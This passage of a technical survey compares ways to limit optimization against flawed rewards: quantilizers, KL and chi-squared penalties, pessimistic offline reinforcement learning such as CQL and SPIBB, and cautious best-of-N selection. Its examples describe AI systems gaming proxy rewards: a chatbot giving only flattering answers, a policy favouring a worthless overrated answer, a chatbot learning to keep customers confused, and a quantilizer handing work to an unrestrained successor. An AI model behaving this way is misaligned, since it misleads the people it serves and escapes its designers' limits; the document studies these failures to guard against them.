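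The trader could instead quantilize over whole plans. With q = 0.1 and a ten-step plan, the original limit of ten times the base policy's hidden cost still applies, but this is only as selective as keeping the top 79% of options at each step, because 0.79 to the tenth power is about 0.1. Long plans therefore get very little optimization per step.

*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* offers a compromise for problems with a finite number of situations. It replaces the unknown cost of a whole plan with an unknown penalty for each action in each situation, and gives an algorithm that finds the best policy with a manageable amount of computation. The crash fits this model only if each situation's description includes the earlier purchases.

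A learned base policy creates a further risk in long episodes. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) trained a language model to play a teacher, with a limit on its total KL from an imitative base model. The trained teacher often gave empty replies. An imitative model tends to continue a pattern, so after a few empty replies it predicts another, and giving more of them adds little to the KL. In longer conversations with the same total limit, empty replies became more frequent under a limit of 20 and stayed about as frequent under a limit of 10. A quantilizer with a KL of 10 would have a q of about 1 in 22,000, so these limits are loose for a single decision. But a system that quantilizes with q = 0.1 at every step can exceed a total KL of 10 in five steps.

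A quantilizer might also hand its work to a less cautious system. Demski and Garrabrant observe that it has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds a successor. MIRI answers that building a maximizer would be a bizarre action under a sensible base policy, so the quantilizer would rarely do it. This offers less protection over a long series of decisions than for a single one.

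### How much performance does it cost?

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that quantilizing restricts a system's planning and execution uniformly, which would significantly reduce performance, and does not expect the benefits to justify that loss. The paper gives no measurements for this. The loss is small when scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, since a 0.1-quantilizer then averages only 0.05 below the top score. The objection is much stronger for tasks that the base policy almost never solves. If the base policy succeeds once in a million attempts, a 0.1-quantilizer succeeds at most ten times in a million, however accurately the score identifies success.

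Taylor's paper includes a possible reply, targeted impact, in which the quantilizer has to keep its impact low only within a chosen domain. MIRI suggests that this could bring more of the benefits of maximizing without a proportional rise in cost. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* says it is unclear where the improvement comes from, because the resulting algorithm looks the same as the ordinary one.

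In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) replace the single score, which they consider too restrictive for many applications, with acceptable ranges on several measures. For example, the target might be to buy ten apples or oranges in total for at most one euro each. Many policies usually meet such a target, and the system can use explicit safety criteria to choose among them. The planner doesn't need a trusted base policy, but it must have an accurate model of what its actions will do.

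Shah and colleagues argue that limited optimization is appealing because exploits intuitively seem harder to find than good behaviour. This intuition can be wrong in ordinary cases. If a tenth of the base policy's answers are flattery, and flattery scores higher than any real advice about the carpet, a 0.1-quantilizer will give only flattering answers.

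## How does offline reinforcement learning treat actions its data do not cover?

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of records, without collecting more. Many offline methods restrain an action more when the records contain fewer examples of it, whereas a quantilizer puts the same cap on every answer's density ratio.

### Why the estimates overshoot

Suppose the retailer doesn't want to experiment on customers but has a year of recorded conversations. Each record contains the situation, the chatbot's reply, a reward and what happened next. The retailer wants to know the *value* of each reply, which is the total reward to expect from that point on. A common method called Q-learning estimates it as

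value of a reply = reward now + γ × highest estimated value among the possible next replies

where γ is the discount factor. The next replies include many that never occur in the records. A neural network still gives them values by extrapolation, and taking the highest value tends to select the ones it overrates.

This is the optimizer's curse again, except that each overestimate also raises the estimated value of the reply before it. Suppose there are always ten equally good next replies, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 1.54 too high on average. With γ = 0.99, these errors accumulate until every estimated value is about 152 too high.

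A system that can experiment would try the overrated reply, get a disappointing reward and lower its estimate. Offline training has no such correction, as Kumar, Zhou and colleagues point out in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They compared predicted with actual returns on Hopper, the simulated robot Carey also used. Even with a standard safeguard, which trains two value networks and uses the lower estimate, predicted returns exceeded actual returns by 26 trillion on one dataset and by millions on two others.

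*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that offline methods lower their value estimates where data are scarce, even though the true values there might be high. Researchers call this pessimism. Systems that can experiment often raise their estimates for uncertain actions instead, which encourages them to try those actions and learn.

### Lower confidence bounds

The simplest form of pessimism ranks each action by a low estimate of its value:

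lower bound = average reward − c × standard deviation/√(number of samples)

Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 1, c is 2, and the records cover two pieces of advice about the wine stain:

| Advice | Samples | Average rating | Standard error | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaving foam | 10 | 0.50 | 0.316 | −0.13 |
| Blot | 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.032 | 0.34 |

Foam has the higher average, but blotting has the higher lower bound. Shrinkage towards a prior mean of 0 with a spread of 1 would lower foam's average only to 0.45, so foam would still be the choice.

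Whether the lower bound helps depends on the true values. If blotting is worth 0.4 and foam 0.2, choosing by the higher average selects foam 26% of the time, while choosing by the higher lower bound selects it less than 1% of the time. But if foam is worth 0.6, choosing by the lower bound selects it only 12% of the time, compared with 74% for the average. If the two cases are equally likely, the lower bound does worse overall.

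Pessimism is more useful when many rarely tried options compete. With 100 options like foam, each worth 0.2 and tried ten times, one of them almost always has the highest average. One of them still beats blotting about 54% of the time with c = 2, and about 5% of the time with c = 3. So c has to increase with the number of options.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, prove a guarantee for this approach. Call the amount subtracted from each average its margin, and suppose that every true value lies within its margin of the average. For a single decision, the proof takes one line:

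true value of chosen action ≥ its lower bound ≥ lower bound of best action ≥ true value of best action − 2 × margin of best action

For a series of decisions, the loss is at most twice the sum of the margins along the path that the best policy would take. The data therefore need to cover good behaviour well, but not bad behaviour. In the example, the loss is at most 0.13 if blotting is best but could reach 1.26 if foam is best. The middle step of the proof works for any action, not just the best one, so a pessimistic method can compete with any policy that the data cover well (*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, 2025).

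The margin accounts only for sampling error, not for a bias in the ratings themselves.

### CQL: a penalty built into the value estimates

Counting samples is difficult for a chatbot because almost every reply is unique. Kumar and colleagues' method, conservative Q-learning (CQL), needs no counts. It trains the value network to minimize

½ × average squared error on the records + α × (average value of the new policy's actions − average value of the recorded actions)

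The first term fits the values to the records. The second lowers the values of actions that the new policy favours and raises those of recorded actions, and α is the caution coefficient. For a single decision and a given new policy, setting the derivative to zero gives

CQL value = ordinary estimate − α × (density ratio − 1)

In the earlier example, the base policy outputs "blot" and "salt" equally often, and the new policy outputs "blot" 90% of the time. With α = 1, CQL lowers the value of "blot" by 0.8 and raises that of "salt" by 0.8. The new policy's average value falls by 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.64, which equals its chi-squared divergence from the base policy. Kumar and colleagues prove that, in general, CQL penalizes this divergence averaged over the situations the new policy reaches.

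In practice, CQL's penalty weights actions by their current estimated values, so it lowers the highest estimates most. On the three Hopper datasets, CQL underestimated the actual returns by 7 to 43 points. A version that lowered values without raising those of recorded actions underestimated the returns by 23 to 157 points.

CQL helped most when data were scarce. With 1% of the recorded play of the video game Q\*bert, it scored 14,012 points, compared with 384 for the better of two rival methods. With 10% of the records, the scores were 13,856 and 8,624. On two other games, Seaquest and Asterix, CQL was ahead with 1% of the records but behind with 10%.

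The density ratio depends on the mix of actions in the records, not on how many records there are. If the retailer had 1,000 ratings of foam and 100,000 of blotting instead of 10 and 1,000, CQL with the same α would subtract the same amounts. According to the theory, α could then be ten times smaller and still guarantee a low estimate. But Kumar and colleagues kept α constant for the games and tuned it automatically for robot control. If a developer keeps α constant as data accumulate, CQL will eventually subtract more than the guarantee requires.

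### SPIBB: copying the base policy where data are thin

Giving an unfamiliar action a low value treats it as probably bad. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (SPIBB; Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) instead keeps the base policy's probability for any action with too few samples in a given situation. All the remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those with enough samples.

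Suppose the base policy recommends blotting 50% of the time, salt 45% and foam 5%, and 100 recorded answers follow the same split. With a threshold of 10 recorded answers, foam keeps its 5% whatever its five ratings were. The other 95% goes to blotting or salt, whichever has the higher average rating. A variant lets the new policy reduce the probability of a rarely tried action but never raise it, so it could drop foam after five bad ratings.

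Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB in a small grid where the base policy scores 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6, repeating the experiment 100,000 times with new data. Ordinary learning improved on the base policy on average but fairly often produced disastrous policies, sometimes because the data contained an action only once or twice. The SPIBB variant scored above the base policy even when averaged over only its worst 1% of runs.

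A rival method that subtracted a penalty for rarely seen actions performed excellently on average, but only with a penalty coefficient of 0.003. At 0.002 or below, it behaved like ordinary learning. At 0.004 or above, it tended to stay in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, and ignore the goal.

SPIBB's threshold is hard to derive from theory. For this grid, Laroche and colleagues' formula requires about 8 million samples of every action in every situation to be 95% sure of losing no more than 0.1, but in the experiments a threshold of 20 was enough. Only their original method has a proof of safety, though the variant was usually safer in practice.

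Falling back on the base policy helps more when that policy is good. In randomly generated problems with a very good base policy, only the SPIBB methods avoided serious losses in the worst 1% of runs. With a bad base policy, ordinary learning did better on small datasets because SPIBB kept copying its poor behaviour.

A sharp threshold can also treat an action with 9 samples very differently from one with 10. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the threshold with a limit on policy change that tightens as uncertainty grows. This method allows more risk with uncertain actions but still has a proof of safety.

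### Choosing the confidence level at deployment

The three methods so far fix their level of caution before deployment. Hong, Kumar and Levine (2022), in *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train one network to give lower bounds at every confidence level. For a chosen δ between 0 and 1, it estimates the largest number that the true value exceeds with probability at least 1 − δ. In the simplest version, the amount subtracted is proportional to

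√(log(1/δ)/number of samples)

With a proportionality constant of 1, the two pieces of advice compare as follows:

| δ | Foam | Blot | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.35 | Blot |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.37 | Blot |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.39 | Foam |

During deployment, the system compares the network's predictions with the rewards it receives, and shifts towards the values of δ that fit best. Hong and colleagues trained a system in a grid where 30% of moves went in an unintended direction, then deployed it where 15% did, which made the shorter route past the lava a better choice. CQL kept to the longer route when α was 0.2 or more, while the adaptive system became less cautious over ten attempts and switched to the shorter one.

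On 17 Atari games, the adaptive method scored 59.1, 110.1 and 77.8 on three kinds of dataset, compared with 56.9, 105.7 and 65.8 for CQL. Only the last difference is clearly larger than the statistical uncertainty. When Hong and colleagues fixed δ in advance, the scores were close to CQL's, so the gain seems to come from adapting during play. The adaptation relies on real rewards, so biased ratings could mislead it, as they can a trust region.

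These designs respond differently when the retailer collects 100 times as many records with the same mix of actions:

| Method | Basis for caution | Effect of 100 times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Lower confidence bound | Number of samples per action | Penalty falls to a tenth |
| CQL with fixed α | Density ratio | Penalty stays the same |
| SPIBB | Whether an action has enough samples | More actions pass the threshold |
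| Confidence-conditioned values, δ fixed | Number of samples and δ | Penalty falls to a tenth |

For the Atari games, Hong and colleagues' network could estimate how familiar a situation was, but not reliably how often each action had occurred in it. As a compromise, they scaled a CQL-style penalty by the situation's familiarity. The penalty shrinks as data accumulate, but within one situation it still depends on density ratios.

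*UNIQ* (2026) also adjusts caution by situation. It measures how much the estimates of several value networks differ, and compares this disagreement with a threshold calculated from held-out records. It moves towards a low estimate of the situation's value if the disagreement is above the threshold, and towards a higher one if it is below. It also subtracts a multiple of the disagreement, with the multiple chosen separately for each task. The held-out records come from the same source as the training data, so they can show whether the threshold suits familiar situations but provide little evidence about unfamiliar ones.

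### When caution goes too far

Pessimism can prevent a system from ever discovering that an untried action is better. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, show this with two slot machines. The records cover only the first machine, which pays out half the time. If the penalty for uncertainty is large enough, the system plays that machine forever. They instead average over the second machine's possible payout rates and let the system learn while it plays.

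If there are 100 rounds, the system can play the second machine ten times before settling on the better one. It wins about 90 rounds if the second machine pays out 90% of the time, and about 46 if it pays out 10% of the time, compared with about 50 if it only plays the first machine. The experiment is worth the risk because it loses only about four wins if it goes badly, whereas a single bad experiment with bleach can ruin a carpet.

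Ni and colleagues built a full method, NEUBAY, on this principle. Across 33 datasets it performed about as well as the leading pessimistic methods, and it set new records on seven. It did best when the recorded behaviour was poor, or of medium quality with moderate coverage. NEUBAY plans by simulating hundreds of steps with a learned model of the world, but as a safeguard it still stops a simulation when the model becomes too uncertain. Versions that simulated only a few steps failed because their value estimates were much too high.

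*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) also drops pessimism, on the grounds that pessimism may prevent a policy from coping with new situations. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep pessimism but make its estimates less extreme by calculating values from several recorded steps at a time, which brings the estimates closer to the base policy's actual value. They prove that the resulting policy does at least as well as the base policy, and their method outperformed single-step methods on standard tests.

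Caution during offline training may also make later reward hacking more damaging. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, each with a different strength of penalty for leaving the base policy. They then trained each version further against a group of learned reward models and checked its answers to school mathematics problems. The more cautious the offline training had been, the more damage reward hacking did afterwards. This result is tentative, because three versions would fall in that order by chance one time in six.

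*From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that too much conservatism can suppress behaviour that a policy needs for later learning. It acknowledges the opposing view that offline training only has to provide a stable start. The best level of caution therefore depends partly on whether the policy will keep learning and whether its later mistakes will be easy to correct.

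### The survival instinct

Pessimistic systems can behave well even when their rewards are wrong. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents, many of them on recordings in which the rewards were set to zero, replaced with random numbers, or reversed in sign. On Hopper, agents trained on these altered rewards often moved forward better than the policy that had produced the recordings, and sometimes better than agents trained on the true reward.

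Part of the explanation is that pessimism gives agents an incentive to stay in situations the data cover, which Li and colleagues call a survival instinct. The other part is a bias in the data. A Hopper recording stops when the robot falls, so long recordings show a robot that stays upright. Li and colleagues also removed the final step of each fall before training with wrong rewards, so the algorithm had no data on what a fall leads to.

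Suppose an attempt lasts 100 steps, and the reversed reward gives −1 for each step that the robot stays up. A pessimistic algorithm might assign −2 to each step for which it has no data. Falling after 20 steps then scores −20 − (80 × 2) = −180, while staying up scores −100, so the robot learns to stay up despite the negative reward.

The effect disappeared when the data lacked this bias. All the recordings of HalfCheetah, another simulated robot, last 1,000 steps, and agents trained on them with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. Wrong rewards also did more harm when the recordings came from many different policies, because the agents then had more ways to stay within the data, including bad ones. CQL was less robust to wrong rewards than two methods whose pessimism has theoretical guarantees.

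Good behaviour from a pessimistic agent is therefore weak evidence that its reward was good. A developer might approve a faulty reward after a successful offline test, then use it with broader data or in online training, where the survival instinct no longer hides the fault. Li and colleagues suggest retraining with zero, random and reversed rewards as a check. They summarize the result as

best achievable score / (best achievable score − worst score with a wrong reward)

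If the best achievable score is 100 and the worst score with a wrong reward is 80, the result is 5, and most of the performance did not depend on a correct reward. If the worst score is 20, the result is 1.25.

Data can also be biased towards the wrong behaviour. Suppose satisfied customers leave quickly while confused ones keep asking questions. If the training software treats what follows the end of a conversation as unknown, a pessimistic chatbot may learn to keep customers confused. Li and colleagues warn that even the correct reward may not produce the right behaviour when the data has such a bias.

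### Pessimism in best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling has the same weakness as offline learning, because nothing corrects the reward model's mistakes before the customer sees the answer. Huang and colleagues had proposed limiting how far the selected answers drift from the base policy. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that this is too conservative because it penalizes all unusual answers, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them. They lower the score of each answer separately:

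cautious score = reward model's score − λ × prediction error

The prediction error comes from a second, smaller network. When the reward model processes an answer, it produces an internal list of numbers representing the text. Yu and colleagues train the small network to predict those numbers, using ordinary answers that the chatbot gave to practice problems, which requires no human judgements. The network's predictions are accurate for familiar kinds of answer but poor for unfamiliar ones, so a large error is a sign that the reward model's score may be unreliable.

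They tested the method with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, drawing up to 512 answers per problem. They trained the small network only on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, but also tested it on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and a varied set of reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N, then at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
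|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two sets, the best method ignored the reward model and picked the most familiar answer. The reward model was evidently so poor at judging these problems that giving its score any weight made the results worse. In such cases, a stronger penalty helps mainly by replacing the reward model's score with familiarity as the basis for choosing an answer.

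Results on GSM8K did not depend on setting the penalty's weight exactly. Accuracy at N = 512 rose from 71.2% to 81.0% as the penalty's share of the score rose from 0 to 0.8. When Yu and colleagues trained the small network to predict the output of a random network instead of the reward model's internal numbers, accuracy never exceeded 74.9% at N = 512. The penalty apparently has to be based on features relevant to the task.

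Lowering the small network's prediction error did not make it a better detector. One design had about half the prediction error of a simpler one, but its accuracy at N = 512 was 80.2%, compared with 82.2% for the simpler design. Yu and colleagues think it had also become too good at predicting unfamiliar answers, which made them harder to tell apart from ordinary ones.

In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer to a laundry problem first out of 1,000. The penalty moved it to 996th because it didn't follow the required format, which made it unusual. A wrong answer in the usual format would have had a smaller prediction error, and confident, mistaken advice would look familiar if the chatbot often gave it. Yu and colleagues prove that their method beats plain best-of-N in a simplified setting with linear rewards, but the proof depends on strong assumptions about where the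 reward model's errors lie.

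## Are the five methods versions of one rule?

Some of the methods are versions of one rule. Quantilizers, KL penalties and chi-squared penalties all give the best guarantee against the worst error in some set, but they differ in which errors the set contains. Shrinkage is instead designed to reduce average error, and a trust-region method collects new evidence as it goes.

### What each distance limits

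Call an answer's score minus its true reward its *error*. The average error under a new policy depends on the density ratios:

average error under new policy = base-policy average of (density ratio × error)

A limit on the right-hand side requires some knowledge of the errors under the base policy. If errors are never negative and no density ratio exceeds t, then replacing every ratio with t can only raise the average:

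average error under new policy ≤ t × average error under base policy

This is the quantilizer's guarantee, and it holds however unevenly the errors fall across answers.

Chi-squared divergence deals with errors in both directions if the designer knows their variance. Subtracting the base policy's average error from both sides of the identity leaves the base-policy average of (density ratio − 1) × (error − average error). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

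rise in average error ≤ √(chi-squared × variance of the errors)

KL divergence needs thin tails. Pick any positive number λ, multiply each base probability by exp(λ × error), and divide by M, the base-policy average of exp(λ × error), so that the results add up to one. The KL divergence of the new policy from this tilted policy is KL(new, base) − λ × (average error under the new policy) + log M. It cannot be negative, so

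average error under new policy ≤ (KL + log M)/λ

This is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. If the errors are normal with standard deviation σ, the best choice of λ turns it into

rise in average error ≤ σ × √(2 × KL)

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) applies this inequality to rewards. The same cap holds for any distribution with tails at least as thin as a normal one, while somewhat fatter tails add a multiple of KL to the cap. With heavy tails, M is infinite for every λ and the inequality gives no limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* also proves the converse, that with light tails a limit on KL always limits the average, and the rise in the average vanishes as KL approaches zero.

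The earlier policy that gives a one-in-a-thousand answer half the time has a highest density ratio of 500, which caps its average error at 500 times the base policy's. Its chi-squared divergence of 249 caps the rise in average error at 15.8σ, and its KL of 2.8 caps the rise at 2.35σ. The KL cap is much lower than the chi-squared cap, but it relies on a stronger assumption. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, the policy that added 10 points to the average score with a KL of only 0.02 has a chi-squared divergence of about a million, so a chi-squared penalty would have prevented the move.

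All three distances are summaries of the same density ratios, averaged under the new policy. KL is the logarithm of their geometric mean, and chi-squared is their ordinary mean minus one. Hence

exp(KL) ≤ 1 + chi-squared ≤ highest density ratio

For the policy above, these are 15.8, 250 and 500. A 0.1-quantilizer has the same density ratio, 10, for every answer it gives, so all three equal 10. For best-of-10, Mroueh's formulas give 4.1, 5.3 and 10. A limit on the highest ratio therefore limits the other two, but a limit on KL may still leave the highest ratio very large.

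The KL inequality caps improvement as well as harm. If the true quality of the base policy's answers is normal with a standard deviation of 1, then at a KL of 2 no training method can raise average quality by more than 2. Mroueh also considers a proxy that increasingly overrates answers as KL grows. The cap on true improvement is then a term in √KL minus a term in KL, which is roughly the form that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-N.

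### An adversary who picks the errors

These limits can also be described as a game in which the designer chooses a policy and an imagined adversary then chooses the errors that hurt it most, subject to a fixed bound on those errors. When the limit is on the highest density ratio, the adversary puts all the hidden harm on the answer with that ratio, as *When to Use Quantilization* explains. When the bound is on the variance of the errors, the worst errors are proportional to the density ratio minus one.

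Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, work out the budget for a KL penalty with coefficient β. The adversary may choose any errors that satisfy

base-policy average of exp(error/β) ≤ 1

The worst error in this set is β × log(density ratio). Subtracting it from the score gives exactly the KL-penalized objective, so the true reward is at least this objective for every error in the set.

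In the earlier example, with "blot" and "salt" equally common under the base policy, scores of 1 and 0, and β = 1, the best policy says "blot" 73% of the time. The adversary's best reply is to lower the value of "blot" by 0.38 and raise the value of "salt" by 0.62, so that both are worth 0.62. A policy that always said "blot" would guarantee only 0.31, because the adversary could then lower the value of "blot" by 0.69.

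The budget allows larger errors on rarer answers. An answer with base probability p can be overrated by up to β × log(1/p). For a one-in-a-million answer, that is 13.8 points at β = 1 and 1.4 points at β = 0.1. The set excludes any proxy that overrates the base policy's answers on average. If a proxy overrated every answer by the same amount, the chosen policy would not change, but the true reward could fall below the guaranteed minimum.

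According to *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021), a broad class of penalties has an adversary of this kind, and the choice of penalty limits the errors the adversary can introduce. Finding an adversary behind a penalty is therefore no evidence that the penalty is good. The designer still has to ask whether those errors resemble the ones the proxy actually makes.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that a chi-squared penalty suits the errors of a learned reward model better than a KL penalty. If rewards range from 0 to R and the penalty has weight β, the density ratio of the optimal policy to the reference policy can reach about exp(R/β) under a KL penalty. Adding a chi-squared penalty limits the ratio to roughly 1 + R/β.

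In their example, the base policy gives a decent answer half the time. It rarely gives an excellent answer or a worthless one, say once in 2,000 times each. A dataset of 1,000 comparisons then has a 14% chance of containing neither rare answer, so the reward model may confuse the two. Suppose it scores the decent answer 0.5, the worthless one 1 and everything else 0. With β = 0.05, a KL penalty leads to the worthless answer 96% of the time, compared with 0.35% for a chi-squared penalty.

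In this example, raising β to 0.14 makes the KL penalty give the decent answer 94% of the time. But Huang, Zhan and colleagues construct a harder case in which no β works for a KL-based method. Their own method also needs a good β, and they say it is unclear how to choose the best one from data. In experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, chi-squared penalties often did better than KL penalties.

All these games assume a fixed budget. In a discussion of *when to use quantilization*, a commenter imagines a school system that pays teachers by their students' test scores. A school that hires at random from teachers above some score has a guarantee if the amount of "counterfeit performance" in the pool is fixed. But if teachers learn the rule and all teach to the test, that amount can grow without limit.

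### Discounting uncertain rewards

A KL penalty alone does not discount uncertain scores more than certain ones. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from a reward model that gives a range of possible rewards for each answer. The range could come from an *ensemble*, a group of separately trained reward models.

For each answer, an adversary shifts probability towards the lower rewards in the range, and pays β for each unit of KL between the shifted range and the original. The lowest total the adversary can reach is the *effective reward*:

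effective reward = −β × log(average of exp(−r/β))

If the possible rewards are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the effective reward is μ − σ²/(2β). Training then uses this in place of the score, with the usual KL penalty on the policy.

Three common rules for combining the scores of an ensemble are special cases:

- *Mean aggregation* uses the average score. The effective reward approaches it as β becomes very large.
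- *Worst-case optimization* uses the lowest score in the ensemble. The effective reward approaches it as β approaches zero.
- *Uncertainty-weighted optimization* uses the average minus λ times the variance. This is the normal case, with λ = 1/(2β).

Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer 2 and the other two score it −2. The average is 1.2.

| β | Effective reward | Normal formula |
|---|---|---|
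| 10 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.22 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −13.0 |

At β = 0.1 the normal formula gives a value far below the lowest score, which no weighted average of the ten models could produce. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as the default for small ensembles, because the exact formula depends on finer features of the distribution that can't be estimated from a few models. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of 71% with five models. For heavy-tailed rewards they suggest using low quantiles instead. They give derivations rather than experiments, and the discount helps only if disagreement between the models tracks their real errors.

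In the formula, β sets both how strongly training penalizes distance from the base policy and how far the adversary can lower an uncertain reward. Hahami and colleagues set the two equal for simplicity but say they can differ. A designer can choose β to keep the chatbot's writing fluent without learning how wrong the reward model might be.

They also show that a Bayesian treatment can have the opposite effect. Korbak and colleagues treat exp(r/β) as evidence for an answer. Averaging this evidence over the possible rewards gives β × log(average of exp(r/β)), which is μ + σ²/(2β) when the reward is normally distributed. Uncertainty raises this value because the exponential gives more weight to a chance of a very high reward than to an equal chance of a very low one. Maximizing the expected reward would use μ and ignore σ.

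### One example, every rule

Suppose the base policy chooses each of ten actions with equal probability. Eight actions score 0, with an error standard deviation of 0.5. The ninth scores 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the tenth scores 3 with a standard deviation of 2. The last column of the table gives the average true reward if the true values come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the same prior the shrinkage rule uses.

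| Rule | Each of the first eight | Ninth | Tenth | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.15 |
| Highest score | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.60 |
| Shrinkage | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.92 |
| Lower bound, one standard error | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.60 |
| Lower bound, two standard errors | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.92 |
| SPIBB, threshold of 10 ratings | 0% | 90% | 10% | 0.89 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.76 |
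| KL penalty, β = 1 | 3.2% | 8.8% | 65.2% | 0.47 |
| Chi-squared penalty, coefficient 1 | 8% | 13% | 23% | 0.26 |
| KL penalty on μ − σ²/(2β), β = 1 | 7.1% | 21.0% | 22.0% | 0.32 |
| KL penalty on μ + σ²/(2β), β = 1 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 92.6% | 0.57 |

Shrinkage lowers the ninth action's score to 0.92 and the tenth's to 0.60. With lower bounds, the tenth action scores higher at one standard error (1.0 against 0.7) and the ninth scores higher at two (0.4 against −1.0), so the choice changes at about 1.2 standard errors. SPIBB, which copies the base policy where data are thin, needs sample counts. If a single rating has a standard deviation of 2, the standard errors imply one rating of the tenth action, 44 of the ninth and 16 of each of the others. Because the tenth has only one rating, SPIBB leaves it at its base probability of 10% and gives the ninth the remaining 90%.

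Shrinkage does best in the last column because those averages are calculated assuming that shrinkage's prior is right. Under the same assumption, the variance discount lowers the KL penalty's average from 0.47 to 0.32. The discount makes the tenth action less likely, but most of the probability it removes goes to the eight ordinary actions, whose combined share rises from 26% to 57%. The discount helps when the tenth action is disastrous: if that action's true value is −10, the ordinary KL penalty averages −6.4 and the discounted version −2.0.

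Halving β in the KL penalty can lead to very different policies, depending on whether there is a discount and whether β is halved there too. With no discount, the tenth action's probability is 96%. With a discount that keeps the original β, it is 36%. If β is halved in the discount as well, the action's effective reward falls to −1 and its probability to 1%.

A trust-region method that measures each step from the latest policy moves towards the tenth action if its scores never change. One KL-penalized step with β = 1 raises that action's probability to 65%, a second to 96%, and a third to 99.7%.

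But each step also produces evidence. The first step has a predicted gain of 1.64. If the tenth action is really worth 0.6 and the other scores are right, the actual gain is 0.32, or 19% of the prediction. The classical test accepts this step but halves the radius. With enough new ratings, the tenth action's estimate falls towards 0.6 and the ninth becomes the better target. This correction requires trying the tenth action many times, which is acceptable only if a bad result does little harm.

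### The methods side by side

| Method | Starting point | Distance | Evidence of reliability used | Who sets the coefficient | Error guarded against | Error missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage | Average of similar cases | Gap between estimate and average | Size of the noise and spread of true values | A formula, from data | Random noise | Bias that the estimates share |
| Trust region | Latest policy | Step length or KL | Predicted against measured gain in the classical version; none in TRPO | The algorithm in the classical version; the designer in TRPO | A local model that fails further away | A wrong objective; drift over many steps |
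| KL penalty | Fixed base policy | KL | None | The designer, or a controller with a target KL | Errors with thin tails | Rare, huge errors |
| Quantilizer | Trusted base policy | Highest density ratio | Average hidden cost under the base policy | The designer | Any hidden cost with a known average | Lost hidden benefits; harm that builds up over many decisions |
| Conservative offline learning | Recorded behaviour | Density ratio in CQL; sample counts in other methods | Amount of data, in methods that count samples | The designer, or the system during deployment | Overestimates where data are thin | Biased rewards in the records |

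For tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on action probabilities alone cannot, in general, guarantee an improvement in true reward.

### Where the likeness is exact

All five methods respond to the same asymmetry. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a general limit on what a system loses by choosing the option with the highest estimate. In its simplest form, it is

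loss ≤ underestimate of the best option + largest overestimate of any option

The first term concerns a single option, while the second is large if any option has a badly inflated estimate. Lowering doubtful estimates is therefore usually worthwhile, even if it makes us underestimate good options somewhat. The methods share this reason for caution, but it does not determine how much to lower each estimate.

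Buckman and colleagues also prove that an uncertainty penalty reduces to a penalty on distance from the policy in the data when the uncertainty about every action is set to its maximum possible value. A distance penalty is thus an uncertainty penalty that uses no information about which actions are uncertain.

Buckman and colleagues compared uncertainty-based and distance-based methods in a small grid with up to 200,000 recorded steps. The uncertainty-based method approached the best policy as the data grew, but the distance-based method did not, because its penalty remained even when the data described the grid almost perfectly. They expected uncertainty-based methods to make the others obsolete, but in 2020 they knew of no useful way to compute the required uncertainty for neural networks.

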